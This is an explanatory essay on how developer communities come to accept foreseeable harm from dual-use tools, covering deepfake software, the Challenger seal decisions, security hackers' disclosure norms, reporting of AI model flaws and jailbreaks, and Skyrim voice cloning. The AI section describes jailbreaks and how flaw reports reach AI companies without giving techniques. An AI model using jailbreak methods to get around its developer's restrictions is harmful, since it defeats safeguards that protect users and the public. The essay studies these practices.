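# How developer communities normalize harm when they build dual-use AI tools

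## What it means for a community to normalize harm

Normalization of harm is the process by which a community comes to treat foreseeable harm from its work as ordinary and needing no action. Among people who build AI software, the response that becomes ordinary can look undramatic. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with members of a volunteer project that makes face-swapping software. One leader of the project sometimes learned from crash reports that users were making pornography with the software, and he kept reading the reports for the bugs. He disapproved of some uses of the software, but he wanted it to work better and believed he could not stop anyone from running it.

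### Tools, releases and norms

A dual-use tool has legitimate uses but can also be used to harm people. Satirists and video artists use face-swapping software, for example, and so do people who put a woman's face on a pornographic performer's body without her consent. Some tools lean much further toward abuse, such as DeepNude, which generated fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women. "Dual-use" is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to judge where each tool falls. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, quickly took down copies of DeepNude but did not do the same with the face-swapping code.

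Releasing software means publishing it so that people outside the group can obtain and run it. A company that keeps a program on its own servers can filter requests or switch the program off. A group that releases its code gives up most of that control, partly because others can make a fork, a copy of the code that they develop separately. If the original developers add a restriction, users can move to a fork that lacks it.

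The same holds for open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their output) anyone can download, run and alter. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee and Casper (2025) trace sexual deepfakes mainly to a small number of open-weight models whose developers trained them on web data that included pornography and released them without sufficient safeguards. They argue that developers who release capable video models without such safeguards contribute foreseeably to harm they could have reduced. Foreseeability matters to the definition used here because a community cannot treat a harm as ordinary if nobody in it had reason to expect it.

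A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, backed by approval or disapproval. What they actually do can differ. *Normalization of deviance*, by Luu, uses an example from medicine to explain the habits of software companies. Doctors and nurses know that washing their hands saves lives, but many still skip it. Someone who only watched a hospital ward might conclude that the staff had no rule about handwashing, while someone who only interviewed them might conclude that everybody washed. Research on developers can mislead in the same way. Widder and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, and they caution that such self-reports have limited value for explaining how people behave in context. Researchers need to check a project's posted rules against what its moderators remove and what its members praise.

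"Normalizing harm" can refer to three processes. A group's standard may slip, its members may keep the standard but excuse their breaches of it, or the group may never have held the standard that its critics have in mind. Reminding people of their own rules may help where those rules have slipped, but it will achieve little where the group never had such rules.

### Drift: the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a solid rocket booster joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarizes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's long study of how NASA, the US space agency, came to fly with a seal it knew was faulty. Her study is the standard account of how norms slip. She calls the process normalization of deviance,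 in which an organization gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. In 1977, before the shuttle first flew, a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load when it should have closed. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA site in charge of the boosters, objected in writing. A January 1979 memo called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable," and the Commission found no reply.

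After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inch into one O-ring. Vaughan regards the engineers' response as the critical decision. They had expected no damage, but they judged it acceptable because they reasoned that if the first ring failed, the second would seal the joint. That decision set a precedent, and each later assessment started from damage they had already accepted.

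In 1982, Marshall's managers weakened the backup argument by conceding that the second ring might not seal once the joint had flexed. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and NASA then waived its requirement for a working backup. Several managers told the Presidential Commission that they had still counted on the second ring in all but extreme cases.

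In February 1984, two joints on a single flight showed erosion. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and a ring missing 0.095 inch still held pressure in a laboratory test. Based on that 0.005-inch margin, Marshall recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches, and the review for the next flight accepted some erosion in advance, even though the design had ruled it out.

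Then, on a flight in April 1985, one ring lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

According to Vaughan, the program continued because of how the warnings arrived. Some were mixed, as when a damaged ring was followed by several clean flights that seemed to confirm the repair. Others were weak. The worst damage up to January 1985 followed three unusually cold nights in Florida, but engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and did not expect such a spell again. By the middle of 1985, erosion was appearing on every flight and had become routine. Engineers had raised the air pressure in a pre-launch leak check to make sure the rings sat properly, knowing that the extra pressure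 could blow holes in the protective putty and let gas through. By the Presidential Commission's count, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent as the test pressure went up. Because the engineers had predicted more erosion, seeing it reassured them that they understood the joint.

The people whose job was to catch such a slide missed it. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy in *System Effects*, a later comparison of Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia. Structural secrecy is the way an organization's divisions and procedures keep the seriousness of a problem from those who could act on it, even when no one is hiding anything. On February 8, 1985, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past a ring. Thirteen days later, the top-level flight review received only one reference to the damage,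 which called it acceptable and didn't mention the cold. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for analysis, so they approved what they were given. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests.

The night before the Challenger launch, separation again kept people from knowing what others thought. In a teleconference of 34 people at three sites, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the cold, and four of their managers overruled them during a private break. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's senior decision maker was already listing whom to call to stop the launch.

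Vaughan expected to document misconduct when she began the project, but the archives changed her mind, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She came to see the launch as a mistake by people who had followed every launch rule. The Presidential Commission's findings cast doubt on "every." Marshall did not report the 1981 erosion at the top-level review for the next flight, and word of the 1985 launch constraint apparently never went up the hierarchy as NASA's procedures required. Her central point still holds, because official documents record the acceptances and the engineers who later protested the launch had themselves recommended earlier flights.

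Standards slip in the same way, on a smaller scale, at software companies. Luu describes a widely used add-on for automated tests that reruns a failing test and, as companies commonly use it, reports a pass if any attempt succeeds. He also describes newcomers who are appalled by a team's practices, hear that everyone knows and is concerned, get used to the practices, and give the next newcomer the same answer. These anecdotes, mostly about companies he does not name, illustrate how this happens but don't show how common it is.

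The comparison with volunteer developers is limited because NASA had written standards, formal reviews and, eventually, a disaster that no one could overlook. When a hobbyist's tool harms someone, the victim is usually a stranger and the tool keeps running, so there may be even less to interrupt the drift.

### Neutralization: keeping the norm and excusing the breach

A neutralization is a justification that lets people break a norm they still accept. The idea comes from Sykes and Matza's *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), which argued against a popular theory that juvenile delinquents belonged to a subculture whose code was roughly the respectable code turned upside down. Sykes and Matza argued that many delinquents felt guilt or shame when caught, often admired honest people, and drew sharp lines around whom it was acceptable to rob. Much of the evidence on guilt consisted of clinical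 impressions, which they admitted called for caution.

Sykes and Matza base their explanation on the observation that norms are "qualified guides for action" and rarely absolute. The rule against killing does not cover an enemy in combat, and criminal law recognizes defenses such as necessity. In their account, delinquents privately add to these defenses. Sykes and Matza sorted the additions into five techniques. The software examples below are hypothetical.

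| Technique | What the person maintains | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Forces outside my control brought it about | "I publish code. What people run it on is up to them." |
| Denial of injury | Nobody was really hurt | "Anyone can see that the video is fake." |
| Denial of the victim | The target deserved it, or there is no particular target | "She's famous. She signed up for this." |
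| Condemnation of the condemners | The critics are hypocrites or act from spite | "Those reporters only care about clicks." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | My duty to my own group came first | "I owe it to the other contributors to keep this online." |

Denial of the victim has a less overt form that applies especially well to software. Sykes and Matza noted that when the victim is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction, the offender becomes less aware that there is a victim and may never think of the norm against harming them. A programmer who publishes a model will probably never meet the people whose faces others feed into it.

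*A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, which later extended the original five techniques, cites work that applies the theory well beyond teenagers, to fraud and embezzlement. Sykes and Matza held that the justification often comes before the act and makes it possible. This remains hard to test, because a developer who gives a reason in an interview years into a project may have come up with it before or after the act.

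They were also interested in how an excuse deflects blame, not in whether it is true. A true claim can still deflect blame, as when a lone programmer says, correctly, that they have little control over published code. So recognizing one of the five techniques in a developer's remarks does not show that the remarks are false.

### Groups that never held the norm

Some groups never had a rule against harmful uses, so they don't have to drift from one or excuse breaking it. The free software movement grew up around Freedom 0, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for that principle, holds that a software license must not forbid even use in torture. The foundation doubts that anyone could enforce such a clause. It also expects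 that if developers each banned different uses, such as war or meat production, nobody could comply with all the conditions, and people would turn to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source licensing, openly accepts that freedom for everyone includes freedom for evil people.

This view of what licenses are for does not amount to approval of torture. A developer who holds it sees restricting users as the breach, and a critic who accuses that developer of abandoning responsible release is wrong about the history. But the harm may be just as foreseeable, and the group just as settled in doing nothing about it.

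### How to tell the processes apart

Records of earlier standards are the best evidence of drift. Challenger investigators could compare the 1985 flight reviews with the original design and see how they differed. For a developer community, the comparable records are old forum rules, release notes, license changes and the project's edit history. If an early rule forbade what a later one permits, the norm changed. If the rule stayed the same while exceptions accumulated, neutralization is the better guess. If nobody can find such a rule from any period, the group may never have had one.

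Guilt and concealment are mostly relevant to the other two processes. Drift typically produces neither until after a disaster, because the people involved think they are doing the job properly. Sykes and Matza reasoned that people who believe their conduct is right react to punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom, as conscientious objectors do, while people who accept the rule they broke tend to show shame. Concealment is not always a sign of guilt, since a group that feels none may still hide its work if it expects a hosting site to delete it.

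How members treat objectors is also informative. At NASA the doubters got a hearing, but earlier acceptances had shaped the rules of evidence, so they had to prove with numbers that a joint that had already been used in flight was unsafe. Members who rely on neutralization can be expected to attack the objector's motives. Members who never shared the norm are more likely to answer with a principle, or to suggest that the objector fork the project and run it differently. A single rude reply proves little, and a large community may include all three kinds of member.

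Outsiders can easily misjudge what a community has normalized. Flying with eroded seals seemed normal to the engineers before the accident and deviant to investigators afterward. Vaughan found that the investigators had not learned NASA's language even after three months of well-funded inquiry. Calling a developer community "deviant" can likewise judge it by a standard its members never accepted. The word "harmful" carries a similar risk when the speaker has not said who was hurt and how. But a community's own norms do not settle whether it has caused harm. A woman who finds her face in a pornographic video has been injured whatever norm the toolmakers held, and she had no part in setting that norm.

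Openness also has benefits that members weigh in good faith. Published code lets anyone check what a program does. A contributor told Widder and colleagues about a closed-source face-swapping app whose author had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Members also valued opening up a field that had been confined to universities and large companies. These benefits are real, and a developer who cites them may have weighed them honestly against the harm or may never have considered the harm. What the developer did when an easy safeguard was available is better evidence of which happened than how sincere the reasons sounded.

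## Security hackers and the disclosure of software flaws

Security hackers look for ways to make computer systems fail, and in the 1980s and 1990s many of them practiced on other people's machines. By the early 2000s software companies were hiring them, and the two sides had worked out a norm called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Many of the same hackers had earlier practiced full disclosure, publishing the details to everyone at once.

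Both practices deal with dual-use knowledge. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A clear description of a vulnerability helps administrators defend a network and intruders break into it. Usually only the vendor, the maker of the software, can remove the problem for everyone, by issuing a patch.

The main history of the change is Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on dozens of interviews and on archives from the period. It concludes that hackers won acceptance by negotiating practices for publishing flaws openly and by remaking their image through stunts, work with journalists and the vocabulary of white, gray and black hats, which sorted hackers by their willingness to work outside the law. Some of the interviewees built careers on the story they tell, which makes their accounts less reliable, but the mailing-list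 archives preserve what people wrote at the time. A participant writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog thought the history largely right. His one complaint was that it overlooked the cypherpunks, privacy activists who overlapped with the hackers and worried about government surveillance well before Goerzen and Coleman say anyone did much about it.

### Vague advisories and the Bugtraq list

In the early 1990s, official warnings about flaws came from bodies such as CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone who reported a flaw had to wait while an intermediary reviewed it, sometimes removed information, and issued a vague advisory. Hackers had already been swapping methods on dial-in bulletin boards for a decade. An administrator who relied on the advisories could easily know less about a flaw than the people exploiting it.

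Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list on November 5, 1993, so that anyone could post vulnerabilities and discuss how to fix them. In his welcome message, he said that the list was not about breaking into systems. As Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, the first archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the poster for leaving out the "legal noise." People wrote in from NASA addresses and hacker-run domains. Hackers could now earn the respect of professionals by explaining a flaw well, and the list's members began to call such hackers security researchers.

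Chasin began moderating Bugtraq on June 5, 1995, because of what he called a "ridiculous amount of noise." In later years, moderators also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploit code with malicious programs hidden in it. Members who believed in publishing every flaw still opposed publishing victims' data.

### The campaign against Microsoft

Vendors often dismissed the flaws that hackers reported to them as "theoretical" and told customers that the hackers were the only danger. The Boston hacker group L0pht had a motto that promised to make the theoretical practical. Microsoft became the main target, partly because it was marketing its Windows NT operating system as a more secure alternative to Unix.

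In March 1997, the free software developer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy a Windows NT machine's stored passwords in scrambled form. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. That summer, a hacker known as Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. The company's director of NT architecture twice interrupted from the audience to dispute one of the problems.

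Microsoft employees then arranged a quiet dinner in Las Vegas with Hobbit and two other critics, Yobie Benjamin and L0pht's Peiter "Mudge" Zatko. Benjamin called the dinner a "good first effort." Zatko said he had been ready to walk out after about seven minutes. Microsoft's marketing director for NT told a trade newspaper that hackers performed a service and that the company was listening. But a couple of weeks later, L0pht sent out a long attack on Windows NT along with a new version of L0phtCrack, its tool for recovering Windows passwords.

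The best-known release of the campaign came from another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow. Its program Back Orifice let people easily control a Windows computer from a distance, with or without the owner's consent. The group called it a remote administration tool. When Microsoft objected in 1998, a member known as Deth Veggie replied that the company wanted customers to see the hackers as "the bad guys" and to overlook its own responsibility as the seller of "a digital sieve." Goerzen and Coleman quote the reply in *Hacking Security* and agree with the hackers' central point that they had not created the weaknesses they revealed.

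In Sykes and Matza's terms, Deth Veggie was condemning the condemners. The complaint about Microsoft was fair, but it would have been no comfort to someone whose computer a stranger had taken over with Back Orifice. L0phtCrack and Back Orifice both had legitimate uses, and each group released its tool partly to publicly embarrass Microsoft. Judged by these releases alone, the hackers of 1998 look much like a community that had come to accept harm to bystanders.

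As security work became a profession, some hackers dropped their handles because they wanted credit, and jobs, under their own names. L0pht merged with the security firm @stake in 2000. Microsoft faced pressure both from ridicule and from two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, which infected large numbers of machines running its software in 2001. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft went on to hire former critics, including Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and who started the BlueHat conference to bring hackers inside the company. Hackers who worked under their real names, with employers and clients, had more to lose from a reckless release than anonymous hackers did.

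### The arguments for publication and for silence

Supporters of full disclosure based their case on how vendors had behaved. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* argues that software makers had handled flaws notoriously badly and that open communication between finders and vendors was mostly a myth, so finders turned to publishing flaws instead. Supporters added that attackers often knew the methods already. Publishing them let administrators check their own systems and take precautions without waiting for a company that might never act.

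Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, argued against full disclosure in his keynote to a room full of hackers at Black Hat in 2000. He said it had created armies of unskilled attackers and had done nothing to improve security. Information Security Magazine (2001) reported that he also said people were hunting for many software flaws just so they could disclose them, and the magazine's columnist added that people had made their reputations that way. In an essay for USENIX, the association of computing professionals, Ranum wrote that he no longer believed former black hats had changed their minds about right and wrong. He thought they had found out how much money they could make doing "pretty much the same kinds of things."

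His argument is strongest for software that people are slow to update. Publication gives every unskilled attacker the same information on the same day, and if no patch exists, users cannot protect themselves by updating. Its weak point is the assumption that attackers would not otherwise have learned of the flaws, which nobody could check at the time.

CERT published software flaws after 45 days, a period its vulnerability expert Shawn Hernan defended as a "middle line" in NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure* in 2001. He also favored a compromise on what to publish, saying that the public needed a description and a remedy, while the technical details were useful mainly to security experts.

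A third group of hackers, the anti-security movement of the early 2000s, opposed publication because they believed only underground hackers should know about exploits. Their reasons had little to do with users' safety. Members despised fellow hackers who had gone to work for companies. In *true hacker apostasy*, a 2002 thread on the Full Disclosure mailing list, one contributor agreed with another that most corporate security testers were not hackers at all. When argument failed to slow the industry's growth, some members urged others to break into white hats' systems. These break-ins became so common that professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

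The movement shows that a rule against publishing can exist without any concern for victims. Its followers wanted flaws to stay secret so they could keep using them. Around 2010, some political hacking groups took a more serious point from it and began to argue that reporting flaws to the authorities could itself do harm when governments used security research against dissidents.

### Deadlines and bounties

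L0pht's members came to favor telling vendors first. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond, a L0pht member, wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had recently been fixing the flaws he reported in as little as two weeks. He thought this response made it reasonable to tell the vendor before the public. Private reporting worked for L0pht because vendors knew that the group would publish. Weld Pond noticed that the same companies responded very differently to researchers who had no intention of going public.

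Fixed deadlines turned the threat of publication into a rule. According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to publish for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero, the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, therefore gave every vendor 90 days, then published the details whether or not a patch existed. Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, and the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch was nearly ready.

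Publishing an unpatched flaw puts users at some risk, but Project Zero argues that the risk is small. Its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and it argued that anyone skilled enough to do the rest could have found a way in without help. Vendors also usually patch flaws before the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. It makes few exceptions to the deadline. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that were unusually hard to fix.

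Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws, gave hackers another reason to go to the vendor. Bounty companies now run these programs for thousands of clients and praise their members. *The 2020 Hacker Report*, from the bounty company HackerOne, counts more than 600,000 hackers who are "here for good." In *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), a survey by its competitor Bugcrowd, 85 percent of respondents said that reporting a critical flaw mattered more than making money from it. They were answering a company that pays for reports, so their responses are better evidence of the norm than of conduct. The survey's less flattering finding, that 65 percent had at some point kept a flaw to themselves because they could find no clear way to report it, is more informative.

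Fear of legal action can also keep people quiet. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists and found that half had received at least one legal threat over their work. The survey was a pilot, and people who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond. Still, someone who finds a flaw and expects a lawsuit has good reason to publish anonymously or say nothing, and either choice prevents coordinated disclosure.

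### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The argument over publication depends on whether disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, a question economists began to study in the 2000s. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) modeled how long vendors took to release a patch, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that by then ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers released patches faster than closed-source companies.

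A simpler analysis of the team's data seems to point the other way. Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, separating those the finder had made public from those reported only to the vendor. The curves did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible reason is that finders go public when a vendor has ignored them, which would fill the public group with the slowest vendors. A raw comparison cannot separate that from the effect of publicity, and a statistical model can do so only as far as its data describe the vendors and the flaws.

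Schoen (2022) analyzed 376 flaws that Project Zero had reported to vendors under a fixed deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93 percent of them. The average fix took 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, and only one fix in 2021 missed both the deadline and the grace period. Schoen cautions that the samples are small, that the team's choice of targets changes from year to year, and that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as special because they know the team will publish. There was also no comparison group without a deadline. The closest substitute is Google's account of the slow decade before 2014, but Google also wrote the deadline policy.

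The strongest evidence against early publication concerns exploit code. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had used. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, they found that releasing an exploit before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies act faster. The sample contains only exploited flaws, so it leaves out any case in which publicity led to a patch in time to prevent attacks.

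These findings conflict less than they appear to. A deadline has most of its effect before it expires, because the vendor wants to avoid publication. A study of flaws that became public without a patch will therefore include mainly the cases in which that pressure failed. On this reading, the hackers' claim that vendors needed a credible threat and Ranum's claim that carrying it out helps attackers are both correct.

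### Publishing working attack tools

People who agreed that flaws should be published still disagreed about ready-made tools. In February 2000 a programmer known as Mixter asked on the Information Security News mailing list how a finished program for knocking websites offline differed from the exploits that appeared on Bugtraq every week, since people could abuse both and both proved that an attack was possible. Meehan (2000) answered that the difference was "quite clear," because the finished program allowed "an idiot" to do the damage, while an exploit still took some intelligence to use.

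Project Zero makes a similar distinction when it publishes proof-of-concept code, a small program that shows a flaw is real. It says that administrators need this code to test their defenses and decide which patches to install first. It also says that almost none of the code is ready for use in an attack, but concedes that a complete exploit is different.

The most prominent recent dispute involved GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In March 2021 a researcher posted proof-of-concept code on the site for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Microsoft had issued patches about a week earlier, but many organizations had not installed them and attackers were breaking into their servers. GitHub took the code down within hours. Security researchers objected that the site had long hosted exploits for other companies' products, and some suspected it of protecting its owner.

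GitHub proposed new rules for public comment that April and adopted them in June. They explicitly allow dual-use security research, including exploit code, but let GitHub restrict material when someone is using the site to deliver an ongoing attack. Anyone whose work GitHub restricts can appeal. Restrictions depend on how people are using the code at the time much more than on what it could do, which gives researchers a good deal of freedom. The rules also commit GitHub to leaving most attack tools online until someone misuses them through its service.

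### Reporting flaws in AI models

Disclosure practices developed for flaws that a vendor can fix. In a 2019 speech that Goerzen and Coleman discuss, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told an audience of specialists that the great majority of the harm people suffer from technology comes from "abuse," by which he meant using a product's normal functions to hurt someone. Harassment by a former partner is an example. The security profession had created almost no ways to report this kind of harm.

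AI researchers have proposed a reporting system that would cover both. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), whose lead author was Shayne Longpre of MIT, recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs at AI companies with a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company it concerns. A report may concern several companies because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer tried to prevent, often works on more than one company's models.

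In the follow-up study *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a person who found a jailbreak that worked everywhere had to fill in a different form for each company. Some people posted their jailbreaks on social media instead.

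A researcher who discovers that an image model produces sexual pictures of children may commit a crime by keeping the evidence, a difficulty with no close parallel on Bugtraq. Only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on what to do. Longpre and colleagues built a shared reporting form that includes such guidance, with partners including CERT and the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The form asks a few questions to classify the problem, shows only the further questions that apply, and can then send the report to several developers and incident databases at once. This makes reporting easier, but companies still decide which reported problems to treat as flaws. Google's reward program, for instance, covers three of the four types of prompt attack that the company itself defines.

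### AI-found flaws and the deadlines of 2026

In 2026 AI models also became very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, which strained every part of the norm, starting with bounties. Bounties had paid people for slow, skilled work, but generating a plausible report now took almost no effort. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes polished submissions about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. He stopped curl's bounty on February 1, 2026. The reports later came back in large numbers, and although most were accurate, they were still a burden. Different people running the same tools sent in the same flaws, few included a fix, and each report could take hours to days to assess.

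In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, thinks the basis for the arrangement between maintainers and people who report flaws has gone. He used to tell new colleagues that they owed the finder of a flaw a prompt answer and public credit in return for rare insight and silence until they had a fix. Now maintainers and attackers can both get that insight from a model, so the finder's silence protects users much less.

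It has also become harder to maintain an embargo, the period in which the people preparing a fix keep a flaw secret. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) recounts how the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's AI agents worked out an exploit from his rough idea of an unpublished flaw, before the public patch was available. Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects would have to patch and release much faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

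Two companies changed their disclosure deadlines within days of each other. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had patched it. Since 2021, the team had held back details for 30 days after a timely patch to give users time to install it (Willis, 2021). Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from the patch almost at once, so the delay mostly created a false sense of secrecy. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate over each one.

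Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadlines too. It reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often, but gives no rate.

| Policy | Days from report to publication | Wait for details after an early patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 | 30 days |
| Project Zero, new policy | 90, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Until the fixed deadline |
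| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had not published some high and critical flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although the deadline in its own policy had passed. The NASA engineers Vaughan studied began in a similar way, by keeping a rule but not applying it. Anthropic, however, stated the lapse publicly and gave the maintainers a final 30 days.

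Others doubt that speed is the right response. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the pace of AI should not displace a process that depends on people trusting one another. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) notes that a model can produce candidate flaws quickly, but maintainers must still confirm which are real and decide who may see the details. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's plan for handling such flaws also lets maintainers decide who learns of them first.

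Now that attackers work faster, keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time, because someone else will probably find it. But publishing an unpatched flaw is also more dangerous than it was when turning a report into an attack took weeks of skilled work. The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised this danger, which is why the team is shortening its deadline in stages. The vendors also worried that companies might fix flaws with deadlines before worse ones without them, and that a vendor that could not possibly meet a deadline might come to accept missing it and stop trying.

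## Game modders, cloned voices and cheating tools

Game modders, like security hackers, take apart software that other people wrote, but usually with the owner's encouragement. A mod is a player's change to a game, such as a new character, a different map or an extra panel on the screen. Many studios publish editing tools because mods improve a game at no cost to the company. In 2023, some modders of the role-playing game Skyrim used AI to clone the voices of its actors, in some cases for pornographic scenes. Modders had detailed rules about copying one another's work but almost none about copying a performer's voice.

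### What modders owe one another

In *Mediating Contradictions of Digital Media* (2012), Kow and Nardi studied modders of World of Warcraft, an online game popular in the United States and China. They conducted 6 interviews in person in California, 19 in six Chinese cities, and 9 with Americans by phone and email. They also took part in forums and chat rooms from 2008 to 2011.

The American modders recognized one owner for each mod, normally the original programmer. Others could help, but they could take over a mod only with the owner's permission or once the owner had clearly abandoned it. Because the owner's name stayed attached, a popular mod built its owner's reputation. QuestHelper, which guided players to their destinations, reached 23 million downloads.

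Most modders gave their work away but wanted recognition for it. In China, most players installed bundles of 70 or 80 mods that two companies put together, and few knew who had written them. Two of the Chinese modders whom Kow and Nardi interviewed stopped sharing their work, and another shared little. Kow and Nardi attribute this partly to a general indifference to strangers in Chinese society, but that is much harder to establish than the fact that the bundles hid the modders' names.

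The owner also decided whether to charge or ask for donations, which led to a conflict with Blizzard, the game's developer. In March 2009, Blizzard banned the sale of mods and requests for donations inside the game. It argued that wealthier players should not be able to buy an advantage and that advertisements spoiled the game. Several prominent modders quit or cut back. Blizzard waited, and within two months the argument had faded from the forums.

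Modders' motives are less well documented. In *Modding to the big leagues*, Postigo used two informal surveys run by community members, one of 36 people on a modding forum and one of 22 game professionals, 15 of them former modders. He treats the answers as examples of how modders talk and warns against generalizing from them. Respondents described modding as a craft and a hobby, with a job in the industry as a possible bonus, and felt that the games were partly theirs regardless of the license. Olli Sotamaa found that even modders of a single game had motives ranging from play to hacking and artistic work. In his dissertation, he describes game cultures as a mixture of resistance, exploitation and mutual benefit.

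This research covers modders' dealings with one another, players and game companies, so it can't establish what modders thought they owed to actors. The rules of Nexus Mods, the main site for sharing Skyrim mods, are better evidence. As of April 2026, the site's *File Submission Guidelines* forbid uploading another user's work without permission, even with credit. If an author has posted no terms, other users must assume that they need permission. Staff step in when someone ignores an author's terms.

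The guidelines also protect game companies by letting modders use copyrighted material only with permission. To protect people outside modding and the games industry, the site bans harassment and may remove content that is abusive toward a real person. The guidelines are very detailed on some subjects, including what underwear a fictional child may wear, but have no rule on cloned voices.

### From splicing to cloning

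Skyrim modders had long given characters new lines by splicing together pieces of the game's recorded dialogue. Dan Ruta's program SKVA Synth instead generated speech from typed text, using models trained on voices from the game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Skyrim modders are getting creative with this AI text to speech tool* covered it as a curiosity and mentioned a mod in which characters compliment the player's naked body.

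By 2023, modders could get much more lifelike results from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. They extracted an actor's lines from the game files, uploaded them and typed a script. Gfinity Esports' *Skyrim's modding community is locked in an intense ethical debate* quotes JaySerpa, a well-known modder who saw the problem early. He wrote that joining two existing lines was "quite different" from training an AI on someone's voice and making it say anything at all. He expected actors to object and decided to be cautious.

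That April, Nexus Mods announced its position in *AI-Generated Content in Modding*. The company allowed AI-generated mods but said it would remove one, if appropriate, after a credible complaint from an affected creator or rights holder, which could be the actor or the game company. It advised modders to avoid the tools unless they had explicit permission for everything they used. It also told users not to report such mods unless they were the affected party, and warned that misusing the reporting system could get them into trouble.

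The company gave two main reasons. It believed its existing guidelines already covered AI content, and it did not want to damage modding's reputation with industry professionals by refusing reasonable removal requests. Concern for that reputation would lead the site to act once an actor complained, but gave it little reason to look for cloned voices before then.

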